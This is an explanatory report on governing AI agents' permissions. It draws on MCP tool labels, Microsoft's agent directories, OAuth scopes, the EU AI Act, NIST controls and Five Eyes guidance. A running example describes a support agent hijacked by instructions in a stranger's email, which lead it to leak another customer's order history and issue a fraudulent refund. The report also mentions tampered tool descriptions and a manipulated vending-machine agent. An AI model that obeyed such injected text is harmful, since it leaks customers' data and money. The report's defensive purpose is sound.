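| Event | Hashing the tool's listing | Pinning a local copy |
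|---|---|---|
| The supplier adds instructions to the description | Detects it | Prevents it |
| The supplier changes a label | Detects it | Prevents it |
| The supplier changes the code but not the description | Misses it | Prevents it |
| An outside service that the tool calls changes | Misses it | Misses it |
| The tool was malicious when the shop approved it | Misses it | Misses it |

Hashing descriptions is worthwhile because altered descriptions are an effective attack, as the RATION tests showed. But hashing can't show that the code still matches the description, and the shop can't pin the code on a hosted server. For the 82% of Ox's flagged components that were malicious from the first observed version, hashing and pinning would both have preserved the malicious version.

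Pinning delays security fixes until someone reviews and installs them. Reviewing changed descriptions may be manageable. Afsar cites a study of 19,099 servers in which only 8.6% rewrote their registry descriptions over 89 days. Those descriptions summarize whole servers, though, and the descriptions of individual tools may change more often.

### Proposals for new labels

By March 2026, developers had filed five proposals for new labels or related features. The most relevant, "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations", came from GitHub and OpenAI after they found gaps while using MCP in live products. Other proposals would mark tools that return unsafe output or handle secrets. An interest group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division, Cloudflare and Anthropic formed to assess the proposals together. Its charter lists six. The July revision of MCP includes none of them.

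The group is also considering labels on a tool's results, which would help when an agent reads a mailbox. read_inbox can return a message from the shop's owner or from a stranger, and a fixed label on the tool can't distinguish between them. If each message had its own label, the client could require approval for refunds and replies only after the agent had read a stranger's text. The support agent would still need approval nearly always, but an employee's assistant could do much of its work without interruption.

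More labels would fill the gaps in the support agent's table, but a server could still deliberately mislabel its tools. In its March post, the project distinguishes hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which something must enforce. It recommends network controls or an isolated environment for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't leak data. New labels would probably also be optional, and more than half of the tools in Afsar's sample don't have the existing four.

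The shop could add its own labels without waiting for the standard to change, because MCP lets developers attach their own named fields to a tool. It could add "strangers can write this", "contains personal data" and "can send data out" to its four tools. Ordinary clients would ignore these fields, but the shop's own software could copy them into the inventory and check whether any one agent has all three.

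If a tool from another supplier is labeled as able to change data or reach outsiders, the shop can copy the label into the inventory with little risk, because an error would only lead to an unnecessary review. If the tool is labeled read-only or closed, the inventory should show the label as unverified until someone has tested the tool or read its code.

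## Company agent directories: which agents and access grants are on record

MCP's labels describe tools but don't show which of the shop's agents use a tool or who is responsible for those agents. Software companies now sell agent directories that collect this information in one place, much of it automatically. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work* (2026) reports that Microsoft uses its own directory to find the owners and risks of hundreds of thousands of internal agents, too many to list by hand.

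Microsoft handles agent identities and the agent inventory in separate products. Entra Agent ID gives an agent an identity, an account that other systems can recognise and grant access to. Agent 365, which became generally available in May (Microsoft, 2026), holds the inventory. Microsoft directs administrators there for the full list because Entra shows only agents that have an Agent ID.

Even the full list can have gaps. Microsoft says an agent made in Copilot Studio, its agent-building tool, appears there immediately. But some older blueprints (the templates developers use to create agent identities) don't appear until someone registers them.

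### The support agent's entry

Suppose the shop built its support agent in Copilot Studio. The fields below come from Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* and Wombatech's *Understand agent details in Microsoft 365 admin center*, a copy of Microsoft's page about Agent 365.

| Question | Field | Support agent's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent is it? | Name, description, publisher, platform | Support agent, made by the shop in Copilot Studio |
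| Who is responsible? | Owner and sponsor | An engineer, and the head of customer support |
| Is it running? | Status | Active |
| What access does it have? | Granted permissions | Read mail, send mail |
| What can it read? | "Can read" categories and knowledge sources | Email, order records |
| What can it do? | Tools | The four tools |
| What has it done? | Sign-in logs and usage | Dates, sessions, errors |
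| Who can write to what it reads? | None documented | |
| How much can it refund? | None documented | |
| Which actions wait for approval? | None documented | |

The lack of a field for who can write to the data matters most for prompt injection. An entry that lists "Email" would look the same whether the agent reads an internal mailbox or a public support address. Copilot's entry would have had the same defect before EchoLeak. "Public sites" is more helpful because a reviewer can infer that outsiders wrote some of the text. The shop could export the inventory and add a column for whether outsiders can write to the data, with "yes" as the default for any agent that reads email or public sites.

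The tab for data and tools can be empty because the developer configured none, because that type of agent doesn't support the fields, or because the information hasn't reached Agent 365 yet. The shop should therefore treat a blank tab as "unknown". Any content in the tab comes from the platform that runs the agent, so it shows declared permissions.

According to Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints*, an owner manages an agent's configuration, while a sponsor is accountable for its purpose and for access reviews. Microsoft requires every blueprint to have a sponsor but only recommends an owner. The sponsor is a natural choice for the owner column in a risk register because that person can decide whether the agent should exist.

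An agent's total permissions can be hard to work out. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) explains that developers and administrators can set them in several places, including the blueprint and the individual identity. Microsoft notes that permissions granted to a blueprint pass to every agent made from it. If the shop used the support agent's blueprint to make an agent that writes adverts, the new agent could inherit access to customers' mail. Compass Security also found no restriction on giving agents powerful roles such as Owner in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

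### Tools as access rights that someone can revoke

Microsoft's tab for data and tools is read-only, so an administrator who objects to a tool has to ask the developer to remove it. Ping Identity's *Agent Governance* describes a product that instead treats each connected tool as an entitlement, an access right that a reviewer can confirm or revoke. The product imports agents from Amazon, Microsoft and Google platforms, assigns each a human custodian, and schedules reviews like those companies already run for employees' access. The support agent's issue_refund tool would be listed separately, and someone would have to decide periodically whether to keep it.

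Ping also lets a company prohibit combinations of tools, much as Noyan's design does for permissions. Ping's example stops one agent from having both an asset lookup tool and a benefits search tool. The shop could similarly stop an agent from having both read_inbox and issue_refund, which would flag the fraudulent refund. Ping's example matches tools by name, so whoever writes the rule needs to know which tools bring in outsiders' text.

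The product also needs a separate collector program to import more than basic details such as an agent's name, ID and owner. Without the collector, a reviewer can't check an agent's tools. The documentation advertises detection of unapproved "shadow agents" but lists support for them as planned. The product governs access grants, while other Ping products enforce limits on live requests. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, security chief at the data company Immuta, suggests asking any such vendor whether its product can prevent an authorised agent from accessing data it doesn't need or only report the access afterwards.

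### Whose authority the agent uses

An agent can act under its own identity, with access that administrators have granted it directly. No user has to sign in, as Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* explains. An agent can also use delegated access, acting for a signed-in employee who has consented. Its access is then limited to what both its own permissions and the employee's allow.

The third option is a shared service account, where several programs use the same credentials. For example, if an old order system accepts only one key, the shop might give the support agent the key that its bookkeeping program already uses. Microsoft documents a different third option, a user account created for one agent, which avoids the sharing.

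| | Own identity | Employee's delegated access | Shared service account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | The agent and its sponsor | The agent and the employee it acts for | The account and every program that uses it |
| Access to record | What administrators granted the agent | The overlap of the agent's and the employee's permissions | Everything that any of the programs needs |
| Audit trail after a hijack | The support agent sent the data | The employee sent the data, with the agent's ID in another field | The account sent the data |
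| Way to stop the agent | Disable its identity | Disable its identity or withdraw the consent | Change the key, which also interrupts the other programs |

The entry also has to include the type of access. Microsoft lists User.Read.All, which covers every user's full profile, both as a delegated permission and as an application permission, which needs no signed-in user. If the inventory gives only the permission's name, readers can't tell whether an employee's own rights limit the agent.

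Delegated access is often safer for an assistant that only its user can instruct, because the employee's permissions limit what the assistant can do. But it suits the support agent badly. The strangers who write to the agent don't have accounts in the shop's directory, so the agent would have to act for an employee, perhaps the head of customer support. An attacker who hijacked the agent would get any access that both it and the employee had. Under the rule that David C cited, the agent should instead drop to the stranger's privileges, but the directory has no entry for the stranger.

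Tracing an agent's action can also require several logs. In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber traced an email with the subject "Here is your invoice", which an agent had sent to an outside address on an employee's behalf. The mail log identified the employee and included the agent's ID, but the network address in it belonged to Microsoft. Graeber found the real address by matching that entry to a log of requests to Microsoft's systems, then matched it to a sign-in log to find the agent's name. No field showed that the agent was using delegated access, so he inferred it from a combination of two values.

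None of the three logs contains the text the agent read before it sent the email, so the shop would still need its own log linking each tool call to the message that prompted it.

Agents have become easier to find in Microsoft's logs. An earlier Microsoft FAQ says that audit logs don't distinguish agents from other identities by default, but a later Microsoft page describes a field that marks agents. If the support agent and the bookkeeping program share a service account, a field like this can't tell them apart. Scott points out that a log showing only that a service account read sensitive data doesn't show who authorised the access or why.

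The support agent should have its own identity. If the shop splits the work into one session that reads email and another that pays refunds, each needs its own. Otherwise the session that reads strangers' email would still have credentials that can issue refunds.

### Why a scope can't express "refunds up to $200"

Microsoft's agents get access through OAuth 2, a widely used authorisation standard. Each agent gets a temporary token listing its scopes, which are the categories of access that a user or administrator has granted. The agent in Graeber's example had the scope Mail.Send. When it sent an email, the mail system checked the token for that scope. The scope doesn't limit who receives an email or what it contains.

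A scope for refunds would work in the same way. If the shop's payment service called it refunds.write, a $20 refund and a $20,000 refund would both require it, because the amount is in the request, not the scope. The shop could create a scope called refunds.write.200, but it would need another scope for every other limit, and the payment service would still have to compare each amount with 200. A daily limit is harder because the agent gets its token before it issues the refunds, so the token can't contain a running total.

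Microsoft has argued that OAuth needs more specific grants for agents, such as access to a single customer's record, one folder, or only the emails from a certain domain. A single-customer grant would suit read_orders, which could then return only the sender's own purchases. Microsoft describes an existing extension, RFC 9396, as a step in this direction but wants something more scalable. RFC 9396 lets a program request structured details, such as the amount and recipient of a payment, instead of just a scope name, though the payment service still has to enforce them.

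Scopes arguably weren't designed to hold business rules, and the shop should put its $200 spending limit in the payment service. A directory that lists only scopes would then show refunds.write and omit the limit. The inventory should record the limit separately, along with the program that enforces it and the date it was last tested.

Coarse scopes also let an agent do more than anyone intended. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, gives the example of an agent with permission to draft replies to support tickets. To improve its drafts, it looks up purchase histories, checks them against billing records and searches complaint logs, all with valid credentials. ISACA recommends monitoring the access an agent uses as well as the access it has. If the directory showed both, the shop could withdraw permissions the support agent never needed and investigate any it suddenly started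 using.

A list of access grants doesn't show everything an agent can reach, and usage logs can't complete it. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* describes how, in 2026, some developers' own agents reached systems they were never authorised to use.

### How many organisations have a complete inventory

There is no good public figure for this. The closest ones come from surveys that vendors commissioned, and they measure related things.

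Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), which the data governance software vendor AvePoint commissioned, is based on 750 respondents in the Americas, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia-Pacific. The share of organisations that didn't know whether employees were using unsanctioned generative AI tools rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026. Those organisations almost certainly lack a complete agent inventory. Many of the others probably lack one too, because a company can know that its staff use unapproved tools without having a list of them.

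ISACA cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 383 IT and security professionals, commissioned by the identity security company Oasis Security. Fewer than 25% of organisations in the survey had documented and formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities. The figure covers only policies. A company may have a list of agents without a policy, or a policy that nobody follows.

The software company OutSystems commissioned the largest of these surveys, which polled 1,879 IT leaders between December 2025 and January 2026. Frontier Enterprise's *Enterprises mainstream agentic AI, but concerned about sprawl* reports that 96% of organisations used AI agents in some capacity. Only 12% had a centralised platform to manage their spread, according to Claw Times, a news aggregator and a weak source. OutSystems sells a platform for building and managing agents, so it benefits from a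 low figure. A small company without a centralised platform could also keep a good list in a spreadsheet.

The way vendors describe the problem may also make the gap in Microsoft's directory harder to notice. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), which draws on a survey of 292 executives and 492 knowledge workers, says organisations must know where their agents are, what they can connect to and what they can do. An organisation could know all of this without knowing which of its agents read text from strangers.

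A survey that asked directly about completeness would have a further weakness, because respondents can't count the agents missing from their own lists. A company can get a better estimate by comparing two lists compiled separately. Suppose the shop's directory has 20 agents, its record of issued keys covers 15, and 12 are on both. The directory is missing three agents that have keys. If the two lists were independent, the shop would have about 20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25 agents, including two on neither list. The real number is probably higher, since an agent that an employee set up without telling anyone is likely to be missing from both.

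## The EU AI Act: classification by purpose

Companies choose what their agent directories record, whereas the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) defines its own risk classes and requires a public register. It applies to companies that supply or use AI systems in the EU, but most of its obligations cover only systems it classifies as "high-risk". This classification depends on what a system is for, not on what it can change, send or run, or on whether strangers can write to the data it reads.

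### How a system becomes high-risk

*Article 6* of the EU AI Act sets out two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. The first applies if the system is, or is a safety component of, a product that other EU laws already regulate, such as a medical device, toy or lift, and that product needs a third-party assessment before sale. The second is based on Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

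Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which is the use that its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is the company that supplies the system, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, distinguish intended purpose from foreseeable misuse, which by definition falls outside it. An attacker who hijacks an agent is using it outside its intended purpose, so the chance of a hijack can't affect the system's class.

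The support agent isn't high-risk, because Annex III doesn't cover answering customers or paying refunds. It isn't a safety component either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed that term, and its recitals exclude systems that only assist users or automate a service. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same result for a service agent that looks up order histories and processes refunds. The paper lists a transparency rule and data protection law as the main obligations, and would call the agent high-risk only if it fed into credit or insurance decisions.

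Suppose the shop buys a model that reads CVs and gives each applicant a score. The model has no tools, and the score appears as plain text on a recruiter's screen. The system is high-risk because Annex III includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. In a similar example from the European Commission's draft, recruiters can override the rankings, but the system is still high-risk because they rely on its scores. Such a system could rank women or disabled people too low even without an attacker or write permission.

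A provider can exempt an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person's assessment. A tool that only converts CVs to a standard format might qualify, but a system that profiles people never does.

The table shows how several changes to the support agent would affect its class under the Act and under Meta's Rule of Two, which classifies agents by their powers.

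| Change to the support agent | Meta's Rule of Two | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The refund limit rises from $200 to $20,000 | All three properties | Not high-risk |
| The agent gets a shell | All three properties | Not high-risk |
| An employee approves every reply and refund | All three properties, with supervision | Not high-risk |
| One session reads email and another pays refunds | Two properties in each session | Not high-risk |
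| The agent also ranks job applications sent to its mailbox | All three properties | High-risk |

In the last case, the shop would also take on the provider's duties, because it would have given the system a high-risk purpose that its supplier didn't intend. Adding human approval wouldn't remove the agent from the high-risk class. Splitting the work into sessions helps against injection, but it wouldn't change the agent's class or the effect on a rejected applicant. The Commission treats linked components, including those of agents, as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

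### Guidance on agents

The Act doesn't define "agent", but the European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of questions and answers, that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover agents. The Commission calls its views on regulating agents "only preliminary".

The draft guidelines could bring some general-purpose agents into the high-risk class. If a provider markets a system for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising promoted such uses. An office assistant like Copilot might be high-risk on this reading, but only because employers could use it to rank job applicants; a flaw like EchoLeak wouldn't affect its classification.

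The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026.

Under another part of the Act, the Commission can consider a general-purpose model's autonomy and tool use when deciding whether the model poses "systemic risk". But the resulting duties fall on the model's developer and don't depend on which tools the shop connects.

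The support agent is already subject to Article 50, which since 2 August 2026 has required that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. According to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), the Commission's November guidelines list fraud among the harms this rule should reduce. The law firm objects that the people most responsible for fraud are the least likely to label their content. In a hijack of the support agent, the fraudster is the person reading the label. The disclosure is useful to customers, but it also confirms to the attacker that a model is reading the mail.

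### The duties that would help

If the support agent were high-risk, five articles of the Act would bear on a hijack.

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse, even though such misuse didn't count towards the classification. The provider must also judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. Meeting these requirements for the support agent should produce something close to the register entry the shop needs. However, the article focuses on health, safety and fundamental rights, so it fits the data leak better than the fraudulent refund.

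Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, in a way that helps identify risks. The shop's log would also need to link each tool call to the email that prompted it, which Article 12 doesn't specify.

Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override its output and stop it, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action. A stop button would do little against a hijack that takes four calls, because the hijack may finish before anyone looks. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) likewise finds the oversight rules ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

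Article 15 comes closest to covering prompt injection. It requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. Nannini and colleagues argue that any technical standard for this article must address limits on an agent's privileges that are enforced outside the model. They infer this from the law, because most draft standards were still confidential when they wrote. They also report that recent research on attacks against agents came too late for the drafts.

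Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. The six-month minimum would help an investigator who learned of a leak weeks later.

None of these articles explicitly requires a permission inventory, but a provider could hardly comply without one. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider's basic task is to list the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects, because these determine which EU laws apply. Under the Act, the shop can choose whether to make such a list. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Act only encourages companies below the high-risk class to adopt codes of conduct and follow the high-risk requirements.

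### What the EU database records

Article 71 establishes a database of Annex III systems. The European Commission's *Article 49* requires providers to register themselves and their systems before putting the systems on the market or into service. Deployers that are public authorities must also register, and other deployers may, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Most of the database is public, but entries for policing and migration are not.

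The European Commission's *Annex VIII*, as amended in July 2026, lists the registration fields. A provider of a high-risk system fills in up to 13 of them, many about contacts, certificates and the countries where the system is available. No field covers tools or permissions. The table shows the questions that a permission inventory should answer alongside the nearest fields.

| Inventory question | Nearest field in the EU database |
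|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | Provider's name and contact details |
| What is it for? | Intended purpose, and the components and functions that the system supports |
| What can it read? | A "basic and concise" description of its data, inputs and operating logic |
| Who can write to what it reads? | None |
| What can it change, send or run? | None, though the attached instructions for use may explain it |
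| Which credentials does it use? | None |
| Which actions wait for approval? | None, though the instructions may explain it |

Deployers submit less about the system itself. They link to the provider's entry and summarise their assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and data protection.

A provider that claims an exemption for an Annex III system must still register the system, stating its purpose and the condition for the exemption. The Omnibus deleted two fields from this shorter form, including the summary of the provider's reasons. The support agent wouldn't be registered even on this form, because its use isn't in Annex III.

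It would be unreasonable to expect a public database to list agents' credentials, since a list of what each agent can reach would help attackers choose targets. A field for the types of action a system can take would carry less risk, and would let a buyer distinguish a CV-screening model that only produces scores from one that also emails rejections.

### The dates after the Omnibus

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for regulated products, and the Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union said it delayed the duties because the technical standards and the national bodies that would supervise the rules were both late. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are fixed and won't move automatically if the standards are late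 again.

A high-risk system already on the market when its date arrives is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This matters for agents because they often gain tools after launch. If the shop's CV model went on sale in 2027 and gained access to email in 2028, someone would have to decide whether that change was significant. Nannini and colleagues say one of the specific difficulties in applying the Act to agents is the related question of when an agent's changing behaviour amounts to a "substantial modification".

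### The case for classifying by purpose

Classification by purpose suits the harms the Act mainly addresses. An unfair CV score can keep someone from getting a job even if the model has no tools and nobody attacks it, and a rule based on permissions would not cover that harm. A provider also knows the intended purpose before it sells a system, whereas its customers often choose the permissions later. The support agent's supplier may not know whether a shop will connect the agent to a payment service or how high the refund limit will be.

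That second advantage is weaker for agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use and a fairly stable level of risk afterwards. They describe an Anthropic experiment in which an agent ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices. The agent lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5, and users could easily manipulate its decisions. Running a vending machine isn't an Annex III use, so the agent would not be high-risk under the Act despite these failures.

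Defenders can reply that security belongs in other laws, which do cover much of what the AI Act omits but don't fill the gap for the shop. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements, including vulnerability handling, for hardware and software sold in the EU, but the shop doesn't sell its agent. The NIS2 directive requires organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure to manage cyber risks, including access control and supplier security, but the shop probably falls outside those sectors. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with IT suppliers, but the shop isn't a financial firm. Even a bank's DORA entry would describe the supplier, the service and the business function it supports, so it could look the same whether the agent's refund limit was $200 or $20,000.

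The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the shop and requires security appropriate to the risk wherever an organisation processes personal data. It therefore covers the leaked order history, whatever the agent's class under the AI Act. This partly answers the objection that the Act leaves an agent that can leak personal data outside its high-risk class, even though data protection is a fundamental right. The GDPR doesn't cover the fraudulent refund, which is mainly the shop's own loss.

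The shop should therefore record the AI Act class in a separate column of its register, along with the intended purpose that the class depends on. If "not high-risk" appeared in the exposure column, a reader could take it as a judgement about hijacking. The shop should also review the class when it puts the agent to a new use, rather than when it grants a new permission.

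## NIST, US federal inventories and the Five Eyes guidance: adapting existing security tools

The shop could also manage its support agent with the tools security teams already use for ordinary software. The best-known collection is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). US federal agencies must follow it, and many companies adopt it voluntarily. Each control is a short requirement, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in, and optional enhancements make it stricter. Reddy and Gujral used this catalogue to classify the steps of EchoLeak.

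| Control | What it requires | Applied to the support agent | What the shop must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM-8, component inventory | An accurate and complete list of a system's components | The agent's software and its four tools | Which facts to record about each one |
| AC-6, least privilege | Only the access that assigned tasks need | Order lookups limited to the sender's purchases | Which tasks the agent should have |
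| AC-4, information flow enforcement | Approved rules for where information may go | An email can't set the amount or recipient of a refund | What the rules are |
| RA-3, risk assessment | An estimate of the likelihood and size of harm | The entries for leaked data and fraudulent refunds | How to estimate likelihood |

### Inventory, least privilege and risk assessment

CM-8 lets the organisation decide what its inventory records about each component, as shown in *Configuration Management* from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for assessing cloud services. NIST's examples, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-8*, include software owners, version numbers, licences and network addresses. An inventory with only those fields might list issue_refund, but it wouldn't show that the tool pays out money or that nobody approves the payments. CM-8 allows the shop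 to record both facts but doesn't require it to.

Organisations must omit from a system's inventory any component they have assigned to another system. This avoids double counting, but it would exclude the bookkeeping program that reads the payment records the agent changes. At Cline, the equivalent was the nightly release workflow.

The control CM-13 would fill part of this gap. It requires a map of every system operation that processes personal data, including the components involved and their owners. The support agent's map would show order histories passing from read_orders through the model to send_reply. The map would help less with a stranger's instructions, which may contain no personal data.

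AC-6 limits users, and processes acting on their behalf, to the access their tasks require. A reviewer applying AC-6 should notice that the agent can look up every customer's orders, and should narrow that access. But the agent's job includes sending replies and paying refunds, so the reviewer would leave both permissions in place, and a hijacked agent could steal $200 using only those two.

One enhancement, AC-6(8), comes closer to the rule David C cited, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text. It stops chosen software from running with more privileges than the user who runs it. NIST explains that users may otherwise indirectly gain privileges nobody assigned them, as happened with Hardy's compiler. The control is hard to apply to the support agent because it's unclear who runs it. NIST's explanation refers to the organisation's own users, and a stranger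 who emails the shop isn't one. If the shop named the head of customer support as the user, AC-6(8) might permit everything the agent does now.

AC-14 is harder for the shop to satisfy. It requires organisations to identify the actions that users can take without identifying themselves, and to justify them in the system's security plan. If people who email the agent count as users, a complete list would include "obtain a refund of up to $200" and "obtain another customer's order history". The shop might be able to justify the refund, but probably not the release of another customer's order history.

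RA-3 requires an organisation to identify threats and vulnerabilities, estimate the likelihood and magnitude of harm, and update the assessment when the system changes significantly. The shop's two register entries, in the format of NIST's register template, would meet most of these requirements. RA-3 doesn't supply a likelihood, though, and CAISI's hijacking tests showed how much an estimate can change with the attacker's skill. The shop would also have to count a new tool or a higher refund limit as a significant change, which an assessor looking only for new servers and software versions could miss.

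### Writing the refund rule as an information flow

AC-4 comes closest to the rule the shop needs. It governs where information can travel, "in contrast to who is allowed to access the information", as quoted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-4 Mappings*. In the hijack described at the start, the agent had permission for every call it made, but a stranger's text determined whose data and how much money left the shop.

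A workable refund policy for the shop has to specify which details a customer's email may supply and where the others must come from. The rule "untrusted input must not drive a refund", taken literally, would stop all refunds, because each one begins with a customer's email.

| Flow | Rule | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Email to order lookup | The email may supply an order number, but the order must belong to the verified sender | Order system |
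| Email to refund amount | The amount comes from the order record, up to the price paid and never above $200 | Payment service |
| Email to refund recipient | The money returns to the original payment method | Payment service |
| Order record to reply | The reply goes only to the verified address on that order | Mail system |
| Anything else to a refund or reply | An employee decides | Approval gate |

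These rules don't depend on the model detecting an attack. They would have blocked the leak, because the attacker asked for another customer's order, and they would have limited the $200 refund to the price of the attacker's own cheap purchase.

Several AC-4 enhancements match designs that researchers have proposed for agents. AC-4(14) requires filters that allow only fully specified formats, much like the form passed between the two sessions in the split version of the support agent. AC-4(24) requires software to convert incoming data into a standard internal format and then regenerate it. NIST considers this one of the most effective ways to stop attacks and large classes of data theft. The catalogue also says that free text, such as the shop's email, lacks the structure that would make filtering rules easy to write.

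Labels are harder to apply. Under AC-4(1), software compares the labels on information with those on its destination before allowing a transfer. The shop could label each email "untrusted", but the model's output is new text and wouldn't automatically inherit the label. A related control, AC-16(1), requires a system to attach labels as information is created and combined. To be cautious, the shop could apply the "untrusted" label to everything the model writes after reading a stranger's email. Every refund request from the support agent would then carry the label, so the payment service would still have to check the details against the order record.

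AC-4(9) provides for human review of flows that software can't decide. At an October 2026 event reported by MeriTalk (2026), an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection said a person must always be involved. A security lead at the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies could manage this at every step after staff cuts, and preferred restricted privileges and continuous monitoring. The flow table is a compromise between these positions, since employees see only the cases that the fixed rules don't settle.

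A supplier's statement that it complies with AC-4 is weak evidence that it has any such table. The base control leaves the policy blank, and NIST's examples include firewalls that filter network traffic. FedRAMP's *Access Control* includes AC-4 and AC-6 in its Class C and Class D baselines (sets of required controls), but it doesn't include labels, human reviews or fully specified formats in any baseline. It does include AC-4(21), which separates flows of different kinds, but a supplier could meet that by separating incoming from outgoing network traffic. The shop should ask to see the rules for the agent itself.

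### NIST's unfinished agent overlays

NIST is working on overlays that could fill in these blanks. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and extra guidance. An overlay for agents could, for example, require particular AC-4 enhancements or list the permissions that a CM-8 inventory must record.

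The project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). NIST renamed it COSIS on 20 October 2026, after an executive order told federal departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but it still covers ordinary AI systems. In early December, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed five proposed overlays: generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, multiple agents, and controls for developers. By then, NIST had released only the concept paper, in August 2025, and an annotated outline for predictive systems, in January 2026, so the shop had no agent overlay to apply, even in draft.

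Two related NIST projects don't fill the gap. The Cyber AI Profile, IR 8596, applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Its preliminary draft, from December 2025, covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. It describes outcomes, such as keeping track of assets, so the shop would still have to choose the fields of its inventory.

The other project looks at how existing identity and authorisation standards could apply to software and AI agents. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on it in February 2026. This work could help the shop replace shared keys and trace each action to a particular agent, but not to the email that prompted it.

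### The Five Eyes guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is the most detailed government advice on agents so far. Six agencies from the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance wrote it, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. It sorts risks into five categories.

| Category | What it covers | Example for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Excessive access and stolen identities | It can look up every customer's orders |
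| Design and configuration | Unvetted components, outdated permission checks, weak separation | The order system never rechecks what its key allows |
| Behaviour | Misunderstood goals, deception, unexpected abilities, manipulation | It follows an instruction in an email |
| Structural | Failures that spread between agents, tools and data | The bookkeeping program relies on an altered payment record |
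| Accountability | Opaque decisions, inaccurate answers, poor visibility | The log shows only permitted calls |

One hijack can therefore involve all five categories. A risk manager who wrote one register line for each category would repeat the weakness of the ARC register, which puts an injection and its consequences on separate lines. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that these risks can interact, and their examples, which describe complete attacks, would make better register entries than the category names.

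The agencies give no totals for their risks or recommendations. The document covers 15 risks under their own sub-headings and discusses design and configuration without one. It lists 108 recommended practices for organisations that build or use agents.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Designing | 14 |
| Developing | 34 |
| Deploying | 23 |
| Operating | 37 |

The guidance also includes 14 recommendations on future risks and, in an appendix, 18 basic security measures to adopt before using agents. The agencies don't rank the 108 practices, and several would do little about this hijack. For example, the agencies recommend that an agent supply a fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call and prove that its code is unmodified. A hijacked support agent would pass both checks, because it is the real agent running the shop's own code.

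The list is long but contains little advice on untrusted data. The agencies write that agents should consider how far to trust each source of data. Under that heading, they recommend only a clear hierarchy of instructions in the prompt and relevant background information, which mainly helps prevent invented answers. David C's objection to markers also applies to the hierarchy, although his organisation helped write the guidance. Elsewhere, the agencies recommend filters for prompt injection and checks wherever information enters or leaves the system.

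Other practices fit the support agent well. The agencies suggest separate roles with clear boundaries, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", which matches the two-session version of the agent. They want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when a person must approve an action. Their examples of actions that need approval include sending data out of the network, so the guidance, read strictly, would require approval for every reply to a customer. They also recommend classifying each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility, which would distinguish the leak from the refund more clearly than a single score for the agent.

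The agencies recommend keeping a registry of third-party components alongside the registry of agents. Agents should use only approved tools, in versions that the organisation regularly checks. This would help protect against altered MCP tools, but the agencies don't list the fields for either registry. They refer buyers to guidance on software bills of materials, which have the permissions gap that Dutta and Moharir described. An organisation could therefore keep both registries without recording who can write to the data its agents read.

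### Low-risk and non-sensitive tasks

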